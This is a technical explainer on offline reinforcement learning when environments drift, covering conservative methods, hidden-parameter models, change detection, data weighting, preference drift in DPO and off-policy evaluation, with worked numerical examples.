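# Offline reinforcement learning when the environment slowly changes

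## What is offline reinforcement learning, and where does drift enter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards. Usually it learns by trial and error: the agent acts, sees what happens and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed record of what other people or machines did, such as a hospital's treatment histories or a robot's logs, and doesn't act until training is over. This is useful where a half-trained agent could hurt a patient or break a machine. But most offline methods assume that the environment will be the same when the agent starts work as it was when the data was recorded. This assumption often fails because bearings wear, loads grow heavier and people's preferences change.

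The formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent observes a state $s$ (for a robot, the angles and speeds of its joints) and picks an action $a$ (the forces its motors apply). It receives a reward $r(s,a)$, a number rating the action in that state. The dynamics $T(s'\mid s,a)$ give the probability of each possible next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over a run, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

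Most of the methods below depend on one further quantity, the Q-value. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

The equation can also be used to train a neural network. The network estimates the left-hand side, and training reduces the gap between that estimate and the right-hand side, which serves as the target. The target includes the network's own estimate for the next step, which causes problems in offline training.

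*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial that papers still cite for the definition, describes a learner that must get the best policy it can from a static dataset of transitions $(s,a,s',r)$. The behaviour policy, $\pi_\beta$, chose the actions in the dataset. It may be a human operator, an old controller or a mixture, and its identity is often unknown to the learner. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines the field the same way and still lists distribution shift as a key challenge, because the learned policy may meet state-action pairs that the dataset barely covers.

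### Why Q-values fail for actions outside the data

To outperform the recorded behavior, a policy has to act differently, so the learner must estimate the outcomes of actions that nobody took.

Offline reinforcement learning is difficult partly because the agent can reach states that the dataset doesn't cover. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a case that ought to be easy. The dataset gives the best action for every state it contains, and the learner copies those actions with error rate $\epsilon$ on those states. Over an episode of $H$ steps, the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, because one mistake can carry the agent into a state it has never seen, where its error rate no longer holds and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. If the learner can also visit states under its own policy and get the right answers there, the guarantee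 improves to $H\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the guarantee drops from 10 mistakes to 0.1, leaving aside a constant.

This shift in states causes harm only once the agent acts, whereas a shift in actions causes errors during training. The Bellman target needs $Q(s',a')$ for the action $a'$ that the *new* policy would take, and the network outputs a value even if the dataset contains no example of that action. Suppose that ten untried actions are all worth 0 and that the network's estimates are off by +1 or −1 at random. The highest estimate is then almost certainly +1, and a policy trained to maximise Q will pick that action. The overestimate enters the target for the preceding state and spreads from there. An online agent would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it during training.

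Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a 2019 experiment. SAC, an algorithm that trains a policy and a Q-function together, learned from fixed datasets of a simulated running robot. The policy's actual return rose at first, then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so ordinary overfitting is a poor explanation.

### TD3+BC, CQL and IQL

TD3+BC restrains the policy. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3, an online algorithm whose policy outputs a single action $\pi(s)$ for each state, and added a behaviour-cloning term, a penalty for straying from the logged action:

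$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 2.5 divided by the average absolute Q-value in the data. This division keeps the balance between reward-seeking and imitation from depending on the units of the reward. The only other change to TD3 is to rescale the state features. On fifteen datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark, the normalised scores summed to 979, compared with 595 for pure cloning and 764 for CQL. The CQL score comes from a rerun of the official CQL code, which does worse than the published figures. Training took 39 minutes, compared with more than four hours for CQL. Replacing 2.5 with 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but 1 or 4 lowered scores on some tasks.

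Fujimoto and Gu also reported that the performance of every offline-trained policy they examined, including their own, varied widely from one episode to the next in an environment that never changed. This complicates the study of drift, because some of the bad episodes in a test of changing conditions would have happened without the change.

CQL, or conservative Q-learning, works on the Q-values instead. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training loss:

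$$\min_Q\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{squared Bellman error})$$

Here $\mu$ is a distribution that favours actions with high current Q-values. The first expectation pushes those values down and the second pushes the values of logged actions up, so an action keeps a high estimate only if the data supports it. Kumar and colleagues proved that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value. With the push-down term alone, the bound holds for every state and action in the data's support. Adding the push-up term loses this pointwise guarantee but gives a tighter bound on the policy's average value. In both cases, the true value is the value in the MDP that produced the data, so the theorem gives no bound on the policy's return if the dynamics change afterwards.

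IQL, implicit Q-learning, avoids the question altogether: it never evaluates an action that the dataset lacks. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, introduced a second network $V(s)$, which estimates how good the better logged actions in a state are. It trains on an asymmetric squared error,

$$L^\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

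At $\tau = 0.5$ this is ordinary regression, and $V$ settles at the average over logged actions. At $\tau = 0.9$ the loss penalises an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so $V$ moves up towards the best logged action, reaching the maximum as $\tau$ approaches 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes 0.7 as a compromise between exploiting the best observed actions and trusting noise. The Q-function then trains on the target $r + \gamma V(s')$ with a plain squared error, because an asymmetric loss applied directly to these targets would also favour lucky transitions, where a mediocre action happened to end well. Finally, the policy imitates the dataset, giving each logged action a weight of $\exp(\beta(Q-V))$, so it copies better-than-usual actions more strongly.

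These methods are old by the field's standards, but people still use them. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, used several base policies in their tests, including TD3+BC and IQL. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) criticise the methods' shared principle in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the classical approach as "learn once, deploy as-is" and argue that its caution is a drawback when the agent could keep adapting after deployment. If training drives an action's probability to nearly zero, that action is hard to recover later, even if new experience would show that it is now the right one. They accept that some conservatism may still be necessary, because overestimated Q-values return once a method relaxes it, but they also point to recent evidence that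 planning over long horizons can be another way to limit the overestimates.

### Where change enters

TD3+BC, CQL and IQL guard against policies that stray from the dataset, but not against a dataset that is out of date. Writers use "distribution shift" loosely for both problems, and Ni and colleagues are right to separate them. Poor coverage leaves part of an unchanged environment unknown, whereas a change in conditions makes previously correct knowledge wrong, and more data from the old environment will not fix that.

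Drift violates the assumption of stationarity, which is that the dynamics and reward function stay the same at every step of every episode. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this assumption as the foundation of most leading algorithms. It can fail at three points in an offline agent's lifecycle.

Wear and tear or evolving preferences may change the environment while the data is being collected. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Datasets with Structured Non-Stationarity* (Ackermann, Osa and Sugiyama, 2024) studies this setting. In such data, the same action in the same state has one outcome in January and another in June. A learner that pools the data treats the difference as noise, while a more careful one has to decide, among other things, how much of the old data to keep.

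The environment may change between data collection and deployment, when nobody is recording. The dataset can then be internally consistent but out of date, as when a robot's logs come from a dry floor and it starts work on a wet one. No analysis of the dataset will reveal the change, so the agent can find out only by acting.

Conditions may keep changing during deployment, after the policy has stopped learning. Ada and colleagues train on data from a stationary environment and then test on a long series of episodes, each with a different, unknown error in the sensor readings. In this case, the agent's recent experience contains information about present conditions, provided the policy has some way to use it. Real wear is not confined to one stage. A pump that deteriorates while engineers log its behaviour keeps deteriorating in storage and in service.

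As for what changes, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, sort problems by scope (which parts of the decision process vary) and by driver (what makes them vary). Four kinds of scope matter most here:

- **Dynamics:** friction, load or wind alters what an action does.
- **Reward:** the goal moves, as when a robot assists someone whose preferences gradually shift.
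- **Sensors:** the physics and the goal stay put, but the readings are off, for example by a calibration error that lasts all day.
- **Body:** a motor weakens or a limb breaks. To the agent this is a change in dynamics, except that losing or gaining a joint can also change which states and actions exist.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between passive change, which outside factors cause, active change, which the agent's interaction with the system causes, and hybrids of the two. For example, rust that forms on a bearing as it ages is passive change, while wear that speeds up when the agent drives the bearing harder is active change. Much of the work on drift assumes passive change, which lets the agent forecast the change without considering its own plans, but this assumption is doubtful for mechanical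 wear.

The pattern of change over time matters as much as its scope. Drift is change in small, ordered steps, so the recent past helps predict the near future. A jump is an abrupt change to a value that the previous one does not predict, so an agent can prepare for drift but can only detect a jump and react after it happens. Either can happen between episodes or within one. *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests much of this range, with wind that follows piecewise-linear or sine curves and wind that switches abruptly within and across episodes. The target speed, which sets the reward, changes only in discrete steps across episodes, because continuous changes to it were generally unstable. Some real series fall between drift and jumps. Ada and colleagues take their sensor errors from energy and finance data, which can change sharply from one episode to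 the next and still follow a pattern that a forecasting model can partly exploit.

### Hidden parameters

Reasoning about drift requires a model of what is drifting. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) uses the example of a person swinging bats of different weights and lengths. A few numbers account for all the differences between the bats, so learning each one from scratch would be wasteful. In a hidden-parameter MDP, a vector $\theta$ of such numbers enters the dynamics, $T(s'\mid s,a,\theta)$. Each task starts with a new $\theta$ drawn from a fixed distribution, and $\theta$ stays constant until the next task. The agent never observes $\theta$, but it knows when a new task begins. In the original definition, the reward function is the same for all tasks.

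Their cart-pole experiment, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright, shows that a hidden parameter can measurably alter the dynamics without changing the best policy. The model learned from seven combinations of pole mass and length, then received 50 data points from each new setting. Its squared error in predicting the change in the pole's angular velocity was one sixth that of a model that pooled all the data and ignored which pole it came from. The two models predicted changes in position and angle about equally well. The best policy was the same for every pole, which was to move the cart in the direction the pole was falling.

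Independent draws are a poor description of wear. If the load was heavy yesterday, it will probably be heavy today. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, therefore defined the dynamic-parameter MDP, in which the hidden parameter $z$ is still constant within an episode but evolves between episodes by a fixed rule,

$$z^{i+1} \sim p(z^{i+1}\mid z^i)$$

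and may set the reward as well as the dynamics. (Their algorithm for this setting, LILAC, learns online and predicts the next $z$ from past episodes.) The rule contains no action, so the change is passive in the sense above.

Both models are special cases of the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent does not see the state directly, only an observation that depends on it. Here the full state is the pair $(s,z)$, and the agent observes only $s$. Within an episode, $s$ changes according to $T(s'\mid s,a,z)$ and $z$ stays fixed. Between episodes, $z$ is either drawn anew from a fixed distribution, which gives the hidden-parameter MDP, or evolves from its previous value according to $p$, which gives the dynamic-parameter MDP.

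General POMDPs are hard to solve, but the restrictions remove much of the difficulty. Once the agent knows $z$, the problem is an ordinary MDP, and standard algorithms apply to the pair $(s,z)$. Much of the work on drift therefore consists of estimating $z$ from context, the recent experience available to the policy. A policy that sees only the current state can be at a disadvantage because the best action in $s$ may depend on $z$. Sensor errors fit the same scheme, except that the hidden quantity distorts the observation instead of changing the dynamics.

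### A load that gets heavier

For example, suppose a push $u$ moves a load of mass $m$ at speed $u/m$. The target speed is 1, so the correct push equals the mass. In episode $i$ the mass is $m = 1 + 0.01i$, and the agent cannot observe it. The dataset covers episodes 1 to 50, and deployment begins with episode 51, when the mass is 1.51.

| Push tuned to | Push | Speed in episode 51 |
|---|---|---|
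| Episode 1 | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Average of episodes 1 to 50 | 1.255 | 0.83 |
| Episode 50 | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| Episode 51 | 1.51 | 1.00 |

Pooling the data makes the agent 17% slower on the first day, and the loss grows. By episode 100, the mass is 2.00 and the average push produces a speed of 0.63. Even the push from episode 50, which was nearly perfect at first, now produces a speed of only 0.75.

An agent that can use context does much better. If it pushes with 1.255 and observes a speed of 0.831, it can divide the push by the speed to get the mass, 1.51, and push correctly from the second step on. It has no such observation before the first push, so that push depends on how the hidden parameter is modeled. Under a hidden-parameter MDP, the masses in the record are independent draws and their order carries no information, so a push near the middle of the range is a sensible start. Under a dynamic-parameter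 MDP, the order matters. The mass has risen by 0.01 every episode, so the first push should be 1.51. The choice of model determines the result of a one-push episode but hardly matters over a thousand pushes. The forecast is also reliable only while the drift stays regular. If someone swapped in a load of mass 3 before episode 51, a push of 1.51 would give a speed of 0.50, and the agent would have to correct its next push from that observation.

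The example also shows a conflict between drift and the offline methods described earlier. Suppose a skilled operator produced the dataset and chose the correct push in every episode. The logged pushes then range from 1.01 to 1.50, and all of them achieved a speed of exactly 1. A Q-function whose inputs omit mass and episode number will rate them as equally good, so TD3+BC's cloning term pulls the policy to their mean, 1.255, which is the third-best row of the table. The correct push for episode 51 is 1.51, which is not in the record. CQL's penalty works against it, and IQL has no logged instance to imitate. The gap between the needed push and the nearest logged one is 0.01 in episode 51, which a network might well bridge. By episode 100 it is 0.50, as wide as the entire range of masses in the training data.

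## How can data gathered while the environment was changing be used?

In the load example, pooling data logged while conditions changed produced a push that suited none of the later episodes. The alternative is to work out when conditions changed, then discard the older data, give it less weight, or extrapolate from it.

### Testing a log for change

A fall in the recorded rewards is weak evidence that the environment changed, because the operator may have started acting differently. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore tests whether the optimal Q-function, which is the Q-function of the best policy, changed. The optimal Q-function for week 10 is defined as if that week's conditions lasted forever. A new behaviour policy doesn't change it, and as long as it stays the same, so does the best policy. However, the best policy can also stay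 the same when the optimal Q-function changes. The cart-pole experiment showed that dynamics can change without altering the best policy, so old data may remain useful even when the test finds a change.

The data consist of $N$ trajectories recorded over the same period, from time $T_0$ to time $T$. For every candidate change point $u$, except those close to either end, the method fits one Q-function to the data before $u$ and another to the data after it. It then averages the gap between the two fits over the logged states and actions, and takes the largest weighted gap as its statistic:

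$$\max_u \sqrt{\frac{(u-T_0)(T-u)}{(T-T_0)^2}}\;\cdot\;\text{average of }\big|\hat Q_{\text{before }u}(s,a)-\hat Q_{\text{after }u}(s,a)\big|$$

The square root shrinks towards either end of the record, where one of the fits uses little data. Even in an unchanging environment, the fits would differ somewhat because of noise. To estimate how much, the method repeatedly multiplies the leftover errors in the Bellman equation by random numbers and recomputes the statistic (2,000 times in the paper's simulations). The p-value is the share of these noise-only results that exceed the observed statistic.

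The latest change can be found by running the same test on the last few time steps, then on longer and longer recent stretches until it rejects stationarity. The learner then trains on the longest stretch that passed, or on the whole log if every stretch passes.

In simulations with 100 time steps and a change at step 50, the test kept the false alarm rate near the chosen 5%. It was less likely to detect gradual changes than abrupt ones. This is a real weakness when the environment drifts in small steps, because any short stretch of data looks almost stationary and the stretch the test accepts can extend well back into outdated conditions. Policies trained on data after the detected change earned far more reward than policies trained on all the data, and about as much as policies given the true change points. But each change in the simulated deployment reversed the effect of the action, so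 the old data favored the wrong action, and discarding data will rarely help as much in other settings.

A lighter check for drift compares trajectories directly, without rewards or a model of the environment. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (Lee and Shim, 2025) treats each episode as a string of visited states and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn an old string into a recent one. However, a new behaviour policy also changes which states the agent visits, so in a log from several operators, a high count may reflect a change in policy, in the environment, or in both.

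The 2022 paper applied its test to the 2018 Intern Health Study, which followed doctors in their first year of training in the United States. Each week for 26 weeks, each intern had a 1/4 chance of being assigned to receive app messages encouraging physical activity. The state included the intern's recent steps, sleep and mood, and the reward was the average daily step count. Interns might get tired of the messages, so the effect of a message could change over the year. The paper trained policies on the first 22 weeks, separately for three specialties, and evaluated them on the last four. The step counts below are for a reward discount factor of 0.9.

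| Specialty | Interns | Weeks kept after the test | Steps per day, weeks kept | Steps per day, all 22 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 141 | 16–22 | 8,237 | 8,108 |
| Pediatrics | 211 | 17–22 | 7,883 | 7,925 |
| Family practice | 125 | 1–22 | 8,063 | 8,063 |

Discarding old data helped in emergency medicine and hurt in pediatrics. In family practice the test found no change, so both methods used the same data. The differences are small, between 0.5% and about 2% across the paper's two discount factors. They are estimates from another fitted Q-function, because no interns followed the learned policies.

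A plausible explanation for the pediatrics result is that conditions changed twice, and the second change roughly reversed the first. This would fit the p-value, which fell and then rose again as the test included more weeks. The weeks before the first change would then have been relevant again, but the method had discarded them.

*Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) analyses how much such returns can help in a simpler problem, tracking the mean of a noisy signal that jumps $S$ times among $M$ values. A learner that starts afresh after every jump accumulates an error of order $\sqrt{ST}$ over $T$ observations. One that recognises each returning value and pools all its past data reduces this to order $\sqrt{MT}$. With 100 jumps among four values, the first rate is five times the second. But the learner has to infer the jumps, and when it misses a short one,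 data from two values end up in the same block. Reusing that block repeats the error each time. Their algorithm therefore tests whether an old block is compatible with current data and also caps the block's total influence. An intermediate cap gave the lowest error. The algorithm matches the ideal $\sqrt{MT}$ rate, up to logarithmic factors, only if the number of jumps is no more than about $\sqrt{T}$. The problem has no actions or states, but the work suggests a better rule for the pediatrics data than keeping only the latest segment.

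### How much old data to keep

Under drift there may be no single change point to find. Suppose the log of the load example yields one estimate of the mass per episode, with a random error of standard deviation $s = 0.1$, and the mass rises by $d = 0.01$ per episode as before. The learner forecasts the next episode's mass by averaging the last $n$ estimates. Noise gives this average a variance of $s^2/n$. The estimates are also $(n+1)/2$ episodes out of date on average, which makes the forecast too low by $d(n+1)/2$. The expected squared error is therefore

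$$\frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{d^2(n+1)^2}{4}$$

A longer window reduces the noise but makes the forecast more out of date. With these numbers, the best window is six episodes, which gives a typical error (the square root of the expression) of 0.054. Averaging all 50 episodes gives an error of 0.255, worse than the 0.100 from using the last episode alone. The best window grows slowly as the drift shrinks, and halving the drift lengthens it only from six episodes to nine.

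A straight line fitted to the estimates and extended by one episode has no lag if the mass really does rise in a straight line. Its squared error is then pure noise,

$$\frac{s^2(4n+2)}{n(n-1)}$$

and with all 50 episodes the typical error is 0.029, about half that of the best window. This is the benefit of treating the order of the record as information, as a dynamic-parameter MDP does.

The benefit depends on the shape of the drift. Suppose the mass levels off at 1.40 after episode 40. The line fitted to all 50 episodes still slopes upwards and forecasts 1.47 on average.

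| Forecast for episode 51 | Typical error if the mass keeps rising | Typical error if it stops at episode 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Last episode only | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Mean of the last 6 | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| Mean of all 50 | 0.255 | 0.157 |
| Line through the last 10 | 0.068 | 0.068 |
| Line through all 50 | 0.029 | 0.076 |

The line fitted to the long record is the best predictor in the first case but worse than the six-episode mean in the second. A line fitted to only the last ten episodes avoids the bias, but its slope is so noisy that it does worse than the six-episode mean in both cases. Extrapolation therefore needs a long record of regular drift, and a learner with a short or irregular record does better with a recent average.

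These calculations require $s$ and $d$, which are usually unknown. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) describes a way to choose the window without them. In the simplest case, the choice is between the newest data and the whole record. The learner runs a statistical test for a harmful shift between the two. If it finds none, it uses the whole record, because the larger sample gives a more stable answer.

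Many methods replace the sharp cut-off with gradual forgetting, giving data from $k$ episodes ago a weight proportional to $\eta^{k-1}$ for some $\eta$ below 1. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted observations whose average would be just as noisy. If the weights add up to 1, it equals 1 divided by the sum of their squares. In the load example, the best $\eta$ is about 0.7, which corresponds to between five and six effective episodes and gives a typical error of 0.054. The six-episode window has the same typical error, so the only advantage of gradual forgetting here is that it avoids an abrupt boundary.

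*Beyond Discrepancy* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) analyses weighted learning for regression more generally. It splits the excess error of a weighted fit into an estimation part due to limited data, a drift part due to movement of the best predictor, and an approximation part due to a model class that may not contain the right answer. In the window formula above, $s^2/n$ is the estimation part and $d^2(n+1)^2/4$ is the drift part. Earlier theory often bounded the drift part by the discrepancy, which is the largest difference, over all predictors in the class, between a predictor's expected error on the old data and on the new.

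Discrepancy can be badly misleading. In one of their examples, the relationship between inputs and outputs stays fixed while the noise in the outputs grows. Every predictor's error rises by the same amount, so the best predictor stays the same and a learner can safely weight the whole record equally. But the discrepancy keeps growing, so a bound based on it would suggest discarding the old data. Their theorems cover regression, not sequential decisions, but the same mistake is easy to make with a log whose rewards only become noisier. This is a good reason to test for changes in the Q-function, which depends on average rewards, rather than for any change in the data.

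Some training schemes favour outdated data by accident. Prioritised replay trains most often on the transitions with the largest Bellman errors, because the agent is expected to learn the most from them. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) points out that after a change, older transitions often have the largest errors because they no longer match the environment. It proposes factoring an estimate of how much the environment has changed into the priorities.

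### What a variation budget guarantees

Theoretical guarantees for learning under change often rest on a variation budget, an upper limit $\Delta$ on the total change over $K$ episodes. In the simplest case, where a vector $\theta_t$ describes the conditions in episode $t$, the requirement is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{K-1}\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert \le \Delta$$

Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, give a representative result. They assume that the dynamics and rewards are linear in known features. The learner fits Q-values to past data, with exponentially more weight on recent episodes, and adds a bonus to actions whose values are uncertain. As old data loses weight, uncertainty grows again, so the learner retries actions in case something has changed. Performance is measured by dynamic regret, which is the return of the best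 policy for each episode minus the return of the policy used, summed over all $K$ episodes. For a fixed number of features and a fixed episode length, they proved that dynamic regret grows no faster than $\Delta^{1/4}K^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. They also found an error in the proofs of four earlier papers on forgetting in simpler problems, and correcting it weakened the bounds.

Dividing by $K$ gives an average loss per episode of order $(\Delta/K)^{1/4}$, which shrinks towards zero if changes become rarer or smaller over time. Under steady drift, $\Delta$ grows in proportion to $K$, so the bound on the average loss levels off at a constant.

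Such a theorem is of limited use to an offline learner. The proof relies on the exploration bonus, which doesn't help an agent that can't explore during training. The budget also ignores the direction and order of changes. A budget of 0.49 covers both the load's rise over 50 episodes and a single jump of 0.49, so it gives no basis for extrapolation. It also doesn't limit how much the environment can change after the log ends.

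*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes guarantees for offline learning in "nonstationary" finite-horizon MDPs, but it uses that word to mean that the dynamics may differ between the steps of an episode. The dataset consists of independent trajectories that all follow the same pattern, so the environment does not drift from one episode to the next.

### Outdated preferences in language-model training

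In offline training of language models, the reward can drift while the rest of the problem stays fixed. Developers often fine-tune a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person has marked one answer as better. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $a'$ with probability $\sigma(r(a)-r(a'))$, where $r$ is a hidden reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on these pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. If tastes or facts changed while the pairs were being collected, old and new pairs contradict each other, and DPO treats the contradiction as noise.

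Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the reward depend on time and discount each pair by its age:

$$-\sum_i \eta^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i\mid x_i)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_i'\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i'\mid x_i)}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt, $a_i$ the preferred answer, $a_i'$ the rejected one, $t_i$ the time of the judgement and $T$ the present. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and $\tau$ controls how far the new model may move from it. Apart from the factor $\eta^{T-t_i-1}$, this is the ordinary DPO loss. Suppose 900 old comparisons favour answer A and 100 from the latest time step favour answer B. Ordinary training fits a 90% preference for A. If the old comparisons date from 50 steps earlier and $\eta$ is 0.95, each has a weight of about 0.08, and the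 fitted preference for A falls to 41%.

In experiments by Son and colleagues, the discounted version clearly outperformed DPO when preferences drifted and matched it when they didn't. However, they created the drift artificially by switching, suddenly or gradually, between two existing reward models that disagree about matters such as safety, or between the opinions of different groups. Real preferences may change on some topics and hold steady on others, and applying the same discount to every pair would then throw away good data on the steady topics.

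They also proved an upper bound on the loss in expected reward for a simplified class of policies, assuming limited total change and adequate data coverage. The bound is close to what an offline learner needs from a variation budget, since it requires no exploration. But it applies to the reward at time $T$, immediately after the last data. The finished model is static, so it will become outdated if preferences keep changing.

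### Separate histories for separate parts of the environment

A single window or discount assumes that data from every part of the environment go out of date at the same rate. If a blocked corridor changes what happens in two rooms of a warehouse, old records about the other rooms are still accurate. In *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, Maity, Modak and Toso (2026) choose separate history lengths for the reward and the next-state probabilities of each state-action pair. Their data come from a series of deployments, and the environment stays fixed during each one. Between deployments, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the entries in the reward table and in the transition table may change, by any amount.

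For each entry, the algorithm computes a confidence interval from the current deployment, then from the current and previous deployments together, then from the last three, and so on. It stops when no single value lies in all the intervals. Suppose the current data give a reward estimate of 0.50 ± 0.20, and adding the previous deployment gives 0.45 ± 0.14. These intervals overlap between 0.31 and 0.59. Adding a third deployment gives 0.15 ± 0.12, whose upper end of 0.27 is below that overlap, so the algorithm keeps two deployments and uses 0.45, the midpoint of the overlap. Once it has estimated every entry, it solves the resulting MDP exactly.

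They tested this in a simulated MDP with 50 states and four actions. Pooling the full history became steadily worse as deployments accumulated, and restarting each time led to high losses early in every deployment. They also compared separate histories with one shared window for the whole MDP, set by the entry with the shortest history. Over the last 40 deployments, separate histories reduced the average loss by 28% relative to the shared window when four rewards and four transition rows changed at each boundary, and by 65% when only one of each changed. A larger reduction is expected with fewer changes, because the shared window then discards more data that is still usable.

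They also proved that, if changes are sparse enough, the long-run average loss is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon/H}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of observations per deployment. The learner needs to remember only about $1/\epsilon$ deployments. The theorem assumes that the learner knows $\epsilon$ and the deployment boundaries, that the observations are independent and that every state-action pair has some minimum chance of appearing. The method is for online use, but this sampling assumption makes it more relevant to logs than most online theory, because the learner's policy doesn't determine what data it sees. The average loss is also for the policy in use at the start of each deployment, before any new data arrive.

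A typical offline dataset falls far short of the coverage assumption. Sparse change is also nearly the opposite of what a drifting hidden parameter causes. When a load gets heavier, the outcome of almost every push changes slightly, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and selective memory has almost nothing to preserve. The way outcomes depend on the mass stays constant, but a table with a separate entry for each state and action doesn't represent that dependence.

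### Forecasting a policy's value from old logs

Before deploying a policy, an operator would like to know how well it will do next month, and the log only shows how other policies did in the past. Estimating a policy's return from data that another policy gathered is called off-policy evaluation. The standard tool is importance sampling, which reweights the logged rewards by how much more or less likely the new policy $\pi$ was to take the logged actions than the behaviour policy:

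$$\hat J_i(\pi) = \sum_t \rho_i^t\, r_i^t,\qquad \rho_i^t = \prod_{j\le t}\frac{\pi(a_i^j\mid s_i^j)}{\pi_\beta(a_i^j\mid s_i^j)}$$

This gives an unbiased estimate of what $\pi$ would have earned in episode $i$, if the log includes the action probabilities and the behaviour policy had a nonzero probability of taking each action that $\pi$ might take. The estimate can be very noisy. If $\pi$ gives each logged action a probability of 0.9 and the behaviour policy gave it 0.5, the weight after 20 steps is $1.8^{20}$, about 127,000.

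A natural way to forecast is to compute $\hat J_i(\pi)$ for every past episode, fit a trend over time and extend it, as the 2020 method Prognosticator does. Like the fitted line in the load example, this method depends on the trend keeping its shape. It also assumes that change is passive, meaning that the agent's actions don't affect it.

Chandak and colleagues use the example of a robot to show why that second assumption matters. The robot does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and lowers the next day's reward for both gaits. Running is better on any given day, so a method that attributes the wear to outside causes will recommend running every day and speed up the damage. Walking may be better in the long run, but data collected mostly while running will make it look worse than it is, because running largely caused the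 past decline in walking's reward.

Their 2022 method, OPEN, allows the environment to change but assumes that the rule of change stays fixed. This means that, given $\pi$'s performance in one episode and the policy that actually runs, the distribution of $\pi$'s performance in the next episode is always the same. OPEN first estimates $\hat J_i(\pi)$ for each past episode. It then applies the importance weight of episode $i$ to the estimate for episode $i+1$, which corrects for the behaviour policy, rather than $\pi$, having caused the change between the two. It uses these corrected pairs to fit a regression from one episode's performance to the next, then applies the regression repeatedly to predict how $\pi$ would perform if it were the policy being run.

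Ordinary regression would fail at this step because its input, $\hat J_i(\pi)$, is a noisy estimate. Noise in an input pulls the fitted slope towards zero, however much data there is. In a regression through the origin, if the noise is as large as the signal in mean square, a true slope of 0.9 comes out as 0.45, and a slow decline looks like a rapid one. OPEN therefore predicts each input from the previous episode's estimate and regresses on the prediction. Chandak and colleagues proved that the earlier estimate is uncorrelated with the noise in the later one, so the bias shrinks to zero as the data grow, provided that the relationships are linear and successive estimates are correlated. A further reweighting limits the variance.

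The paper tests OPEN on the walking robot, a car whose engine weakens with hard use, a diabetes simulator in which the patient's body oscillates between two states, and a simulation of air ambulances with both wear and outside change. An estimator that ignored change did well when nothing changed but became more biased as change sped up. Prognosticator did better, and OPEN often did better still. OPEN outperformed Prognosticator even on the diabetes task, where the change was purely passive. The paper attributes this to Prognosticator's sensitivity to its settings. When change was fast, OPEN's variance sometimes produced large errors.

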